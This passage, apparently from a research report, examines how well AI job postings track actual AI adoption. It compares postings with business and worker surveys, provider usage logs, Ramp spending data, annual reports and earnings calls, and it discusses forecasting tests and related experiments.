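The table below compares sectors. The posting column shows whether each sector was among the four where Acemoglu and colleagues found the sharpest rise in AI postings up to 2018. This measure is cruder and older than a current AI posting share, but it uses one method for every sector. The survey figures come from Allen, except the health care figure for firms, which is an average of Kent Applied's data for November and December 2025. The manufacturing figures are calculated from the changes Allen reports.

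| Sector | Among the four sharpest rises in AI postings | Firms using AI (BTOS, late 2025) | Workers using generative AI (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | Yes | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | Yes | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate | No | 24% | 58% |
| Health care and social assistance | No | 20% | Below 62% |
| Wholesale trade | No | 13% | 48% |
| Manufacturing | Yes | 12% | About 40% |
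| Hotels and food service | No | 8% | 21% |
| All sectors | | 18% | 41% |

Allen's comparison does not cover energy and utilities, and Acemoglu and colleagues' top four do not include them.

The two surveys rank the sectors almost identically. If we exclude health care, because its worker figure is an upper limit, the only difference is that finance and professional services swap places, and they are just one point apart in the worker survey. The rank correlation is 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. Surveys can therefore produce similar sector rankings even when their levels differ by a factor of two or more.

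The firm and worker surveys agree less about the size of the gaps between sectors. The share of workers who report using AI is about twice the firm figure in information and professional services, but more than three times as high in manufacturing and wholesale trade. Wholesale trade is well below the national average in BTOS, at 13% against 18%, but above it in the worker survey, at 48% against 41%.

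Information, professional services and finance rank near the top in all three measures. Open Minds' *Ctrl + Staff* reports BTOS figures for May 2025, under the old question, of 23.2% in information, 19.2% in professional services, 11.6% in finance and 8.3% in health care. The four sectors are in the same order under the new wording, although finance has moved much closer to professional services, partly through rapid growth before the wording changed.

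### Where they part

The main disagreement is over manufacturing, which is one of the four sectors with the sharpest rise in AI postings but has one of the lowest rates of AI use in BTOS. One possible explanation is firm size. A large car maker that advertises for hundreds of AI engineers would dominate the count of postings, but in BTOS it is one firm among thousands of small workshops that use no AI. The way sectors are defined may also contribute. Allen points out that the official classification puts pharmaceutical companies, which probably use a lot of AI, in manufacturing. An advertisement by the drug company Eli Lilly for a designer who works with generative AI would count towards that sector.

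Health care shows the opposite pattern. It was not among the leaders in AI postings, but the share of its firms using AI has usually been a little above the national average since November 2025. One likely reason is that a doctor's practice can buy software to write up its notes without hiring an engineer. Within the sector, Kent Applied found that nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. Newer postings might not clarify how much the sector uses AI, because many of the AI mentions that Stahle found in nursing and medical technician postings concerned recruiting tools.

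Job postings and surveys differ most in retail. Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills*, studied 595 listed US companies that had advertised jobs involving generative AI. Retail accounted for 29% of these jobs, more than information technology's 19%. Amazon was the leading retailer, and its advertisements provide very little evidence about other shops. In the spring of 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau found that about 14% of retail businesses used AI, compared with 19.8% of all businesses.

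Some of these disagreements arise because an AI posting share counts postings while BTOS counts firms. A fairer comparison would be between the share of firms in a sector that post AI jobs and the sector's BTOS rate, or between the AI posting share and BTOS results weighted by employment. Either should narrow the gap between the two measures in manufacturing and retail, but would narrow it little in health care, where firms buy AI without hiring for it.

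### A direct test by occupation

Gulati and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They searched Lightcast postings for terms such as "generative AI", "large language model", "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineer". They left out "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", which were in use before generative AI. For each broad group of occupations, they compared the share of 2024 postings with at least one of these terms to the share of workers who said they used generative AI, as measured by Bick and colleagues in two national surveys in August and November 2024.

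Occupation groups whose postings mentioned generative AI more often also tended to have more workers who used it, with a correlation of 0.72. Differences in postings therefore account for about half of the variation in reported use (0.72² ≈ 0.52). The official US classification has only 23 such groups, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.4 and 0.9.

Generative AI was far more common in workers' jobs than in job postings. Gulati and colleagues say only that the posting shares were lower, but the size of the gap can be estimated from their sample. Of almost 7 million postings from 2022 to 2024, 29,587, or 0.4%, were generative AI postings. The share in 2024 alone was probably higher, but it would be only about 1.3% even if all the generative AI postings, and a third of the total, dated from that year. By comparison, 26% of US workers used generative AI in their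 jobs in late 2024, according to Bick and colleagues, cited in Henseke's *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026). The share of workers using generative AI was therefore at least 20 times the share of postings mentioning it.

The correlation can be high despite a gap of this size because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If, in every occupation, the share of postings mentioning generative AI were exactly one-twentieth of the share of workers using it, the correlation would be 1. The result supports using such postings to rank occupations, but not reading a posting share of 1% as adoption by 1% of workers.

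Postings also seem to exaggerate how concentrated AI use is. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 54% of the generative AI jobs that Gulati and colleagues identified. In the worker surveys, nearly half of people in those occupations used generative AI, but about one in eight people in personal services also used it, and employers there rarely have reason to ask for the skill.

A more serious limit of the test is that the posting shares correlated just as strongly, at 0.724, with an index of AI exposure. An analyst could therefore have ranked the occupations about as well without postings, by asking which tasks suit AI. To show that postings add information, researchers would have to compare occupations with similar exposure and see whether those with more generative AI postings also have more users.

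The sample also makes the test somewhat easier to pass. All 595 companies had advertised at least one generative AI job, and the analysis covered only the 214 detailed occupations in which such a posting had appeared. It left out small firms and private companies. Because the result depends on a restricted list of terms, it can't validate a tracker that counts any mention of "AI". Such a tracker would include slogans and recruitment notices, which vary by occupation in ways that have little to do with workers' use of AI.

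### How well European surveys agree with each other

A correlation of 0.72 is easier to judge when compared with how closely two surveys agree. Henseke used the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which is based on face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. Of these workers, 12% said they used AI tools such as ChatGPT at work, with national shares ranging from under 3% in Bosnia-Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Henseke compared these answers with the share of enterprises using AI in a separate survey by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office.

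Across 303 combinations of industry and country, the correlation was 0.86. The levels were also close. Among EU employees in organisations comparable to those in Eurostat's survey, 13.8% used AI, compared with 13.5% of enterprises with at least ten employees.

The shares of workers and enterprises using AI match partly by coincidence, since they measure different things. Large enterprises adopt AI more often, so the 13.5% of enterprises that use it employ more than 13.5% of workers, but not all of those workers use it themselves. These two effects cancelled out in Europe in 2024, but not in the United States a year later, when 18% of firms and 41% of workers reported using AI.

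Other European surveys give quite different rates of AI use. A telephone survey in 2024 and 2025 found that 30% of EU workers had used "AI-powered tools" for work in the previous 12 months. Its wording was broader and its period longer than in the face-to-face survey, which had mostly finished by mid-2024. Eurostat's 2025 household survey found that 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the previous three months, and that 46.1% of those had used it for work. That is about 15% of everyone in the age group, including students and pensioners, so the rate among workers must be higher.

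Two large surveys of AI use correlate at 0.86, so postings can't be expected to match either of them perfectly, and 0.72 is respectable. The two correlations are not strictly comparable, though, because Henseke's covers countries as well as industries, and the wide differences between countries make a high correlation easier to achieve. Surveys are an even weaker standard for levels of AI use. Scaling the same European postings to match worker-reported use would give about 12% with one survey and 30% with another.

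## How postings compare with usage records, spending and company statements

AI providers' logs of who uses their products and how much, and records of payments to AI vendors, don't depend on survey respondents, who can forget, guess or exaggerate. Listed companies also describe their use of AI in annual reports and in earnings calls with investors. All these sources can be used to check job postings, but each covers only part of the economy, and often the same part.

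### ChatGPT inside firms

OpenAI sells ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of ChatGPT that an organisation buys and manages centrally for its staff. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and March 2026. The records exclude personal accounts, other subscription plans and software that connects directly to OpenAI's models. All five authors are OpenAI employees or paid contractors.

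Output, measured in tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that already had the product by June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold. If total output started at 100, it rose by about 600, and these existing customers accounted for about 300 of that increase, or about half.

The half of the growth that came from existing customers may not have produced a single job posting. Suppose the insurer in Columbus bought 500 accounts in 2024. Its claims analysts began by asking ChatGPT to tidy up their emails and now have it summarise whole case files. The insurer's output could quadruple with the same staff and the same contract. Chatterji and colleagues also found that use sped up in early 2026 among organisations that had adopted the product at quite different times. This suggests a common cause, such as better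 models, rather than separate projects that each firm might have hired for. New customers account for the other half of the growth, and some of them may have advertised for a person to manage the introduction, but a firm needs few such people, however many employees use the product.

Token counts are an imperfect measure of use because they rise when a model writes longer answers, even if people ask the same questions. Counting users by job avoids this problem. For 1,764 organisations, Chatterji and colleagues linked use six months after adoption to employees' job titles. At the average firm, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users, and executives, founders and partners 9%. Finance and marketing staff each made up about 5%, and sales staff 4%. Many users had no usable job title, so the true shares are probably higher. The researchers didn't know how many people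 each firm employed in each function, so these shares don't show how common use was within each function.

### Claude, Copilot and the limits of one provider

The Anthropic Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) sorts conversations with Anthropic's Claude models by the work tasks they resemble. The conversations come from Claude.ai, used mostly by consumers, and from Anthropic's API, which lets other software call Claude and is used mostly by businesses. Because the index classifies the task and not the person, a student with no job who asks Claude to fix code adds to the figure for programming.

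The index shows that use is uneven even in the occupations where AI postings are most common. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) cites a study based on the index that found meaningful use of Claude for 33% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, although AI could in theory do 94% of them. Anthropic found in January 2026 that the tasks people bring to Claude tend to require more education than those in the wider economy, but also that Claude could do large parts of the work of data entry keyers. A firm that gives its data entry to Claude may stop advertising for keyers, and would have little reason to ask for keyers with AI skills. The June 2026 edition of the index found that work-related requests fall at weekends, though less so in the highest-paid occupations.

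*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines about 5.5 million sessions with Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant for users of Word, Outlook and other office software. It estimates that 82–89% of the assistant's use is for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT. Almost 60% of prompts were requests for information or for improvements to a text, with text editing alone accounting for nearly a quarter. Few job postings now ask for experience with a spellchecker, and employers are unlikely to mention this kind of AI use for the same reason.

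Counts and colleagues also compared banking, manufacturing and consulting. Almost half of consulting employees' work activities were absent from their Copilot use, and bank employees used Copilot less than expected to check data quality. The researchers took about 17,500 conversations from each industry, which shows what people used Copilot for but not how much they used it. The results therefore can't show whether postings rank the three industries correctly. The conversations also came from only five to 11 companies per industry, all chosen because they used Copilot heavily.

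Any single AI provider's records miss customers who use only its competitors. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, can identify payments to all the main AI vendors. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of Ramp's client businesses paid for AI in October 2026, with 44.8% paying Anthropic and 40.6% paying OpenAI. OpenAI's records would therefore miss more than a quarter of the businesses that paid for AI, and Anthropic's would miss about a fifth. Adding the two companies' customer counts together would not fix this, because at least 28.6% of Ramp's clients paid both and would be counted twice.

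Trends from a single provider are also unreliable. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that the share of Ramp's clients paying OpenAI levelled off after rising through most of 2025, while Anthropic's share grew much faster in early 2026. An analyst with only OpenAI's customer list could have concluded that adoption had stalled.

### What businesses pay for

The headline figure of the Ramp AI Index is the share of Ramp's client businesses that paid for an AI product or service in a given month. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) puts this share at 50.4% in March 2026, compared with a US government survey estimate of 18.9%. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains that the company changed its method in June to capture more of the spending by large customers, so some of the increase since March may come from the new method.

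Much of the gap between Ramp's figure and the government's comes from who Ramp's clients are. Kharazian and colleagues accept that their sample of these clients probably leans towards technology-minded firms and office work. In *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (2026), Kharazian reports that a firm's source of funding predicts AI adoption better than its sector does, and that venture-backed firms are especially likely to adopt. If an unusually large share of Ramp's clients are start-ups, its overall figure will overstate adoption across American business.

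Other features of the index make it too low. FRED Blog points out that it leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software. This may explain why Ramp's data put manufacturing ahead of health care in AI adoption, while BTOS puts health care well ahead. Counts of AI postings in the 2010s also put manufacturing ahead. Medical practices that get AI through their existing records software appear in neither Ramp's index nor the postings, which may be part of the reason the two sources rank the industries in the same order.

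Kharazian and colleagues come closest to showing what happens to hiring when a firm starts paying for AI. They linked Ramp's payment records to employment histories from online professional profiles for 21,559 US firms. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months. The third of adopters that spent the most per employee increased their headcount by about 10% over the next two years, compared with similar firms that had not yet adopted. The other two-thirds showed no detectable change.

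The study measured total headcount, not AI postings, and adopters were already growing faster before they adopted AI. Still, it suggests two ways postings could mislead. Most firms that pay for AI show no sign of it in their overall hiring. Heavy spenders hire more people of all kinds and so have more postings that could mention AI, which means a count of firms with AI postings would exaggerate the difference between heavy and light users.

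Some firms replace outside labour with AI, which may leave no trace in postings. For example, a company can stop commissioning translations and buy a chatbot subscription without advertising a job before or after. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) used Ramp's records to study firms that had bought work from freelancers. According to Kharazian and colleagues' summary of the results, firms that had relied heavily on online freelance marketplaces cut that spending and adopted AI more intensively. They spent about three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending.

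Spending is also far more concentrated in technical work than use is. The postings figure below comes from Gulati and colleagues and covers computer and mathematical occupations.

| Measure | Technical share |
|---|---|
| Weekly users of ChatGPT Enterprise at the average firm | 11% |
| Generative AI postings at listed companies, 2022–24 | 54% |
| AI spending by Ramp's clients that Ramp could assign to a department, October 2026 | 72% |

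The three figures come from different firms and years and define technical work differently, but differences this large are unlikely to come from definitions alone. The spending figure is high partly because programming uses a lot of computing. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of AI models, the average coding request in mid-2026 used about 61,000 tokens, according to *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026). The average was about 9,500 for requests that involved neither coding nor agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Postings seem to be a better guide to where AI use is technical and expensive than to how many people use it.

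The technical share of spending can change. Customer service rose from 0.8% of Ramp's classified spending in June to 13.3% in October. If firms are buying chatbots to answer customers, they may post fewer customer service jobs without mentioning AI more often in those postings.

### Annual reports and earnings calls

US listed companies file an annual report, the 10-K, with the securities regulator. The law forbids materially misleading statements in it, so companies have more reason to be careful there than in job advertisements. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used these reports to measure AI adoption from 2016 to 2025 at 510 companies that had belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large listed US companies.

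They first extracted every paragraph containing a term from a list of AI keywords. A language model then scored each company for each year, from 1 for no sign of current adoption to 5 for AI at the core of the company's strategy and finances. For 2024, the retailer Best Buy scored 2 for training employees in AI, the payments company Fiserv scored 3 for using AI in customer service and fraud prevention, and Meta scored 5. In 2025, 21% of companies scored 4 or 5, up from 5% in 2022.

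To check the scores, Yu and colleagues averaged them within each sector and compared the averages with two other sources. The correlation with BTOS was 0.76 for 2023–24, under the old survey question. The correlation with the Ramp AI Index rose from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.82 in 2024 and 0.87 in 2025. They warn that the samples are very different, because Ramp's clients are mostly much smaller than S&P 500 companies. This is consistent with Ramp's lean towards technology, since a 40-person software start-up is both small and unusually likely to use AI.

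Averaging a five-point score can also hide large differences. In 2025, 85% of the banks scored 3 and none scored 5, for an average of about 2.9. The car companies averaged 3.0, although a quarter of them scored 5 and another quarter didn't report any adoption. There seem to have been only four car companies, because Yu and colleagues counted Tesla as a technology company. The scores also measure how much AI matters to the business, so a company where every employee uses a chatbot could score lower than one with a single profitable AI product.

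Neither correlation involves job postings, but the keyword list came mainly from the AI skills that Acemoglu and colleagues had searched for in postings. Shared keywords could overstate the agreement between the two kinds of source. This probably matters little here, because most of the relevant paragraphs contained "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or one of their abbreviations, which almost any list would include.

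Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, compared company statements with job postings. He used a language model to find passages in earnings calls where managers described their own firm's use of generative AI, excluding AI products the firm sold to others, and then checked whether the quoted evidence was in the transcript and was more than a vague mention. For each broad industry, he compared the share of firms that had adopted generative AI, according to their 2024 calls, with the share that had mentioned it in a Lightcast posting in the year to September 2024.

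The posting figures accounted for 45% of the variation between industries in the earnings call figures, a correlation of about 0.67. This is good evidence that postings contain some information about adoption, since managers talking to investors and recruiters writing advertisements have different purposes. But the comparison covers only about 20 industries, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to nearly 0.9. It also provides little evidence about employees who use AI on their own initiative, and Schubert acknowledges that postings largely miss them.

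Postings agree with earnings calls, and annual reports agree with Ramp's spending data, but these results don't establish that postings agree with spending. Two measures that each have a correlation of 0.7 with a third may have no correlation with each other.

### An early comparison with the news

Analysts once worried mainly that news coverage misrepresented which industries used AI. *AI and Industry*, a CSET study (Phinisee, Toney and Flagg, 2021), compared news coverage with job postings in five US sectors: information, manufacturing, professional services, real estate and transport. For the largest job advertisers in each sector, it counted the articles from 2011 to 2019 that mentioned both the company and AI or machine learning.

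The information sector, which includes Google and Facebook, dominated the news, but professional services had the most AI-related job postings from 2010 to 2019. It had 9.1 million, about four times as many as information. Manufacturing came second with 5.8 million, about two and a half times as many as information. Phinisee and colleagues concluded that attention to the technology giants could hide where firms were using AI commercially.

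News coverage probably follows famous companies, but the posting counts are weak evidence about AI. Phinisee and colleagues used CSET's older method, which classified postings by occupation. It counted jobs whose holders could move into AI work with some training, as well as product managers and legal compliance officers, whether or not the posting mentioned AI. By this measure, AI hiring never grew faster than overall hiring in any of the five sectors. Acemoglu and colleagues, who looked for specific skills, found a sharp rise in the same decade. The older method mostly counted technical and business jobs, and consultancies and manufacturers advertise more of those.

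### Postings and usage records have not met directly

No study has come to light that compares AI postings with usage records for the same firms or sectors. Borri and colleagues come nearest. They combined OpenRouter's records, which cover about 2% of the world's AI token consumption, with 34.8 million Lightcast postings by 1,784 listed companies. But the usage data don't identify the companies, so the researchers inferred each company's exposure to AI agents from its share price. For each company, they used 26 weeks of data to estimate:

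stock return = constant + agent exposure × growth in agent use + market exposure × market return + unexplained part

A company has high exposure if its shares tend to rise in weeks when the use of AI agents grows quickly. It may use agents itself or sell chips to those who do. Borri and colleagues show that companies with higher exposure were later more likely to mention AI agents in their filings, but only by 1.4 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure. The measure therefore reflects investors' expectations about a company and is a poor substitute for records of its agent use.

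The results still give some evidence that AI can raise the AI posting share by slowing other hiring. In the six months after Anthropic released a more capable version of its coding agent in September 2025, the number of postings that expected applicants to use AI tools hardly varied with exposure, while other postings grew about 5.2% more slowly for each standard deviation of exposure. At a company with steady AI postings, a 5.2% fall in the others would raise the AI posting share from 6% to 6.3%. But it isn't certain that AI is reducing postings, since Liu and Webber found no fall in total postings at the firms or in the industries with more AI adoption.

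### When two sources agree

Almost every source in this comparison is weighted mostly toward large or technology-heavy firms. In Chatterji and colleagues' sample of listed US companies, the median ChatGPT Enterprise customer had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-customer. In Yu and colleagues' study, 67% of the companies with the top two scores were technology companies. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, and these are mostly venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. AI job postings are about as concentrated.

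Two measures can therefore agree closely because both pick out sectors full of software engineers, even if neither says much about AI use beyond that. A partial correlation removes the influence of such a common factor. For measures A and B and a common factor C:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) ÷ √[(1 − r_AC²) × (1 − r_BC²)]

Suppose that AI postings and AI spending have a correlation of 0.7 across sectors, and that each has a correlation of 0.8 with the share of technical workers. Controlling for that share, the partial correlation between postings and spending is (0.7 − 0.64) ÷ 0.36, or about 0.17. An analyst who already knew each sector's share of technical workers would learn very little about spending from the postings.

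Leaving out technology companies is a simpler test, but it doesn't remove the effect of size. Chatterji and colleagues found that larger listed companies were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise even outside technology. Within the same industry and year, the top 5% of companies by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt it than the rest. Among adopters, larger companies used it less per employee. A count of companies advertising AI jobs could therefore closely match a count of ChatGPT Enterprise customers and still be a poor guide to how much those customers' staff use it.

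A stronger test would compare firms of similar size in the same sector to see whether those with more AI postings also spend more on AI or use it more. Researchers have done the hardest parts separately. Kharazian and colleagues matched Ramp's clients to workforce records, and Borri and colleagues matched 3,689 employers in Lightcast's data to listed companies. Linking Ramp's payments to Lightcast's AI postings would show how often firms that pay for AI also advertise AI jobs.

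## Whether postings change before AI use does

Postings are a leading indicator of AI use only if they change before it does and improve forecasts of later use. Agreement with surveys or earnings calls in a given year doesn't show this. A sector with many programmers, for example, may have a high share of AI postings and a high rate of AI use for a decade without either changing first.

### The forecasting test

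BTOS gives the percentage of firms using AI in each sector every two weeks. An analyst could match those figures to each sector's AI posting share and estimate:

use in six months = *b* × use now + *c* × AI posting share now + month effect + unexplained part

The coefficient *b* measures persistence, since sectors that use a lot of AI today will mostly still do so in six months. The month effect removes anything that affects every sector equally, such as the release of a popular model. The unexplained part is the difference between a sector's actual AI use and the use the equation predicts.

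Postings lead AI use if *c* is reliably above zero. Suppose 20% of firms use AI in each of two sectors, but the AI posting share is 2% in the first and 6% in the second. If *c* is 0.5, forecast AI use is two percentage points higher in the second sector. If *c* is zero, the forecast is the same for both sectors because postings don't affect it.

A fast-growing sector could make postings seem to predict AI use better than they do, because its AI use and its AI postings would both be rising already. Adding the sector's AI use from six months earlier to the regression lets the forecast account for that trend without relying on postings. A regression that predicts later postings from current use would show whether postings actually follow use.

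Survey noise can also make postings seem to predict AI use. If 23% of health care firms use AI but one survey finds 20%, the next survey will probably find about 23%, which looks like growth. If the sector's posting share is typical of sectors with 23% use, it will seem to have predicted that growth. Averaging several surveys to measure current use reduces the problem.

Adding any variable, even a useless one, tends to improve the fit to the data that produced the equation. The proper check is to forecast figures that the equation has not yet seen. An analyst would estimate it on data up to June 2024, forecast December 2024, then move forward a month and repeat, once with postings and once without:

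gain = 1 − (average squared error with postings ÷ average squared error without)

If the squared errors average 3 with postings and 4 without, the gain is 25%. A negative gain means postings made the forecasts worse.

The check also needs postings data as first published. Lightcast keeps recoding its old postings, so a test that uses today's archive to "forecast" 2024 would rely on a skill list that nobody had at the time.

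There is little historical data to test on. The BTOS series based on the old question ran from September 2023 to November 2025, long enough for four six-month forecasts that don't overlap. The new question has allowed about two more, but the two series can't simply be joined because the change of wording affected some sectors more than others.

No published study appears to have tested whether AI postings change before AI use does, though several have a suitable design. Chatterji and colleagues used listed companies' accounts to predict which would buy ChatGPT Enterprise for the first time in a given year. Companies that had accumulated more spending per employee on research, software or overheads were more likely to buy it. When the researchers left out technology and research-heavy companies, only the link with research spending remained clear. A French study by Lo Turco and Sterlacchini,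 summarised in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), found that having data security systems, IT training or websites that collect customer information in 2018 predicted first-time AI adoption in 2020. Adding each firm's earlier AI postings to the predictors could turn either study into a test of postings.

Schubert follows job postings over time and relates firms' remote work before ChatGPT to their later mentions of generative AI in postings. But Schubert uses those mentions to measure adoption, so the result can't show whether postings change before AI use does.

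### What postings have to beat

BTOS also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in the next six months, which provides an alternative forecast to job postings. Liu and Webber report that, under the old question, about 10% of firms were using AI and about 14% expected to be. Firms seem to be optimistic, since those figures imply growth of four points in six months, whereas use grew by 3.9 points in the whole year to September 2025. If firms in every sector exaggerate by a similar factor, the bias would do little harm, because the regression would give their plans a smaller coefficient.

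Plans reported in surveys also cover firms that intend to buy AI software without hiring anyone, which postings miss. Postings have other strengths. Advertising a job takes money and effort, unlike ticking a box in a survey, and postings can identify individual firms and occupations. But they are not much faster than a survey published every two weeks.

Past use may be an even stronger predictor. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) compared BTOS answers from 2025–26 with an earlier Census survey that asked firms about AI use in 2017. In 2017, the share of firms using AI ranged from 1.5% in agriculture to 7.1% in information. Across 19 sectors, the correlation between the two surveys was 0.89. Reported AI use in 2017, long before ChatGPT, accounts for about 79% of the variation between sectors in 2025–26 (0.89² ≈ 0.79).

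That leaves about a fifth of the variation for anything else to explain. If a sector's AI posting share had a correlation of 0.8 with its AI use both in 2017 and today, its partial correlation with today's use, controlling for 2017 use, would be about 0.32. It would explain a tenth of the remaining fifth, or 2% of the total variation. Controlling for last month's use instead of 2017's would probably leave even less to explain.

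Much of this persistence may reflect a general readiness to use digital tools. Gan found that sectors' AI use in the earlier survey correlated at 0.92 with their use of cloud computing and at 0.90 with their use of specialised software.

The 0.89 correlation also depends on counting firms rather than workers. When Gan measured the share of workers employed at firms that used AI in 2017, the correlation with later use fell to 0.32, because a few large firms in retail, transport and manufacturing dominated the figure. AI postings may have the same weakness, since large employers dominate them too.

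Gan also calculated a measure closer to specialist demand, the share of workers in each of 198 industries who were in AI-specialist occupations, such as computer scientists and statisticians, in May 2016. This share had a correlation of 0.57 with later AI use across 45 broader industries, but only 0.21 among industries within the same sector. The data are thin, with no recorded specialists in 158 of the 198 industries, partly because the official figures leave out small numbers. They also describe staff rather than postings, and nine years is a very long period over which to predict AI use. Still, this is the closest thing to a result on whether postings change first, and it isn't encouraging. The share of specialists helped predict which broad sectors would use AI, though less well than the earlier survey did, and was little help in predicting which industries within those sectors would.

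AI exposure is another possible predictor of AI use, and an analyst can calculate it without any postings. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) found that exposure alone accounted for 77% of the variation between countries in the use of Claude, 81% in an OpenAI measure of use and 61% in a Microsoft one. It also examines whether exposure improves on predictions from national income and the share of white-collar jobs. Postings have yet to be tested in this way. Exposure may predict less well across sectors than across countries. But Gulati and colleagues found that generative AI postings tracked exposure about as closely as they tracked workers' use, so postings would also need to predict use better than exposure does.

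### An experiment with German tax advisers

Researchers can prompt employers' decisions about using AI at a known time by changing what they believe about it, then track their plans and vacancies. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, did this with German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. They analysed 1,736 responses, mostly from small firms, with a median of nine employees.

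The advisers first estimated how much of the core work in four tax occupations a computer could already do. The researchers then randomly divided the advisers into four groups. Three groups saw expert estimates for some or all of the occupations, and the fourth saw only its own answers. The expert estimates ranged from 57% for auditors to 100% for tax clerks. For each occupation, around nine in ten advisers or more had guessed lower. Advisers who saw all four expert estimates raised their own by 9 to 13 percentage points on average.

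A change in beliefs of that size raised the share of firms planning to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points, from about 71%, and the share planning to train staff by about five points, from 76%. The survey did not follow firms long enough to show whether they carried out these plans, but Brüll and colleagues cite research by Menkhoff which found that firms' stated plans to adopt AI eventually lead to adoption.

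The researchers found no clear effect on vacancies. They matched the firms to Germany's largest collection of vacancies and checked for new ones from April to August 2025. The chance that a firm had posted any vacancy rose by 0.15 percentage points from a baseline of 1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.19 to +0.50.

Brüll and colleagues conclude that this rules out even moderate effects. It does in absolute terms, but the baseline is only 1.3%, so a rise of half a percentage point would mean almost 40% more firms posting vacancies. At the baseline rate, only about two dozen firms in the sample would have posted any vacancies, too few to show whether the vacancies mentioned AI more often. A firm that decides in March to adopt AI may also need more than a few months to work out whom it wants to hire.

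Still, employers in the experiment became more willing to adopt AI and planned to train their staff, with no visible change in recruitment, although willingness to adopt and recruitment usually move together. Among small firms like these, a survey of plans would have detected a change that a count of vacancies would have missed.

### How earlier technologies spread through postings

Older technologies give some idea of the order in which different kinds of postings appear. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, collected phrases that were new in influential US patents and used Wikipedia to pick out those that name a technology. They then searched for these phrases in about 200 million job postings, almost all from 2010 to 2019. They found 51 million postings that mention at least one of 1,286 technologies, including smartphones, hybrid cars and machine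 learning.

The study dates each technology to the start of a rapid rise in its patents. For machine learning this was 1994, about two decades before the sharp increase in American AI postings. The rise in postings therefore came long after invention, but it could have come before or after the rise in AI use.

Early postings for a new technology tend to be for highly educated workers in the few cities that pioneered it. About 57% of the first jobs are at graduate level, and the share falls by 0.23 percentage points a year. Kalyani and colleagues used the words around each mention of a technology to separate jobs that develop or produce it from jobs that use it. Jobs that use the technology account for much of its spread to other places, while development jobs stay close to where it began. The geographic concentration of low-skill jobs fell by about 3.8% a year, compared with 2.7% for high-skill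 jobs.

If AI follows the same course, postings for jobs developing AI will appear first, in a few places, and postings for jobs that use it will appear later and more widely. A region could use AI heavily for decades without attracting many development jobs, so anyone judging by its few specialist postings would wrongly conclude that little AI was coming.

The slow spread of hiring is another reason to doubt that postings change before AI use does. At the rates that Kalyani and colleagues observed, hiring for a new technology would take more than 50 years to spread evenly across the United States. In Texas, the share of firms using AI rose from 40% to about two-thirds in the two years to May 2026, according to Dodini and Smith's Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article, *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*. The spread of jobs across cities and the share of firms using a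 tool are different measures, but hiring that takes decades to spread is unlikely to give early warning of software that reaches most firms within a few years.

### When ordinary postings fall

Other studies look instead for a drop in postings for ordinary jobs, which should follow if AI takes over some of the work. Acemoglu and colleagues found such a drop at workplaces exposed to AI in the 2010s, but results since ChatGPT's release conflict.

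Liu and Webber related the number of jobs a firm posted in a given month to AI adoption one, three, six and 12 months earlier, using data from September 2023 to November 2025. This runs in the opposite direction to the forecasting test, from adoption to later postings. They measured adoption in one set of regressions with BTOS answers for 72 industries, and in another with each firm's own AI posting share. For firms, the equation was in essence:

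log of new postings = β × AI posting share *k* months earlier + firm effect + month effect + unexplained part

The firm effect means that the equation compares each firm with itself at other times, and the month effect removes the ups and downs of the national job market. The regression covered 1,053,991 firms. Multiplying β by the average AI posting share, 1.6% for all firms and 2.5% for those with at least 300 postings, gives the typical size of the link:

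| Months after the AI postings | All firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% more postings | 0.53% more |
| 3 | 0.09% more | 0.39% more |
| 6 | 0.04% more | 0.18% more |
| 12 | No difference | No clear difference |

Liu and Webber treat the results for all firms as effectively zero and do not claim that AI caused them. The link is strongest after one month and gone after a year, as one would expect if firms advertise AI jobs during general hiring drives. The results show no sign that AI postings come before a cut in other jobs, at least within a year.

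Most of the industry results were also positive, but of the eight, only the link between planned AI use and postings a month later was clearly different from zero. If the eight tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a third of the time.

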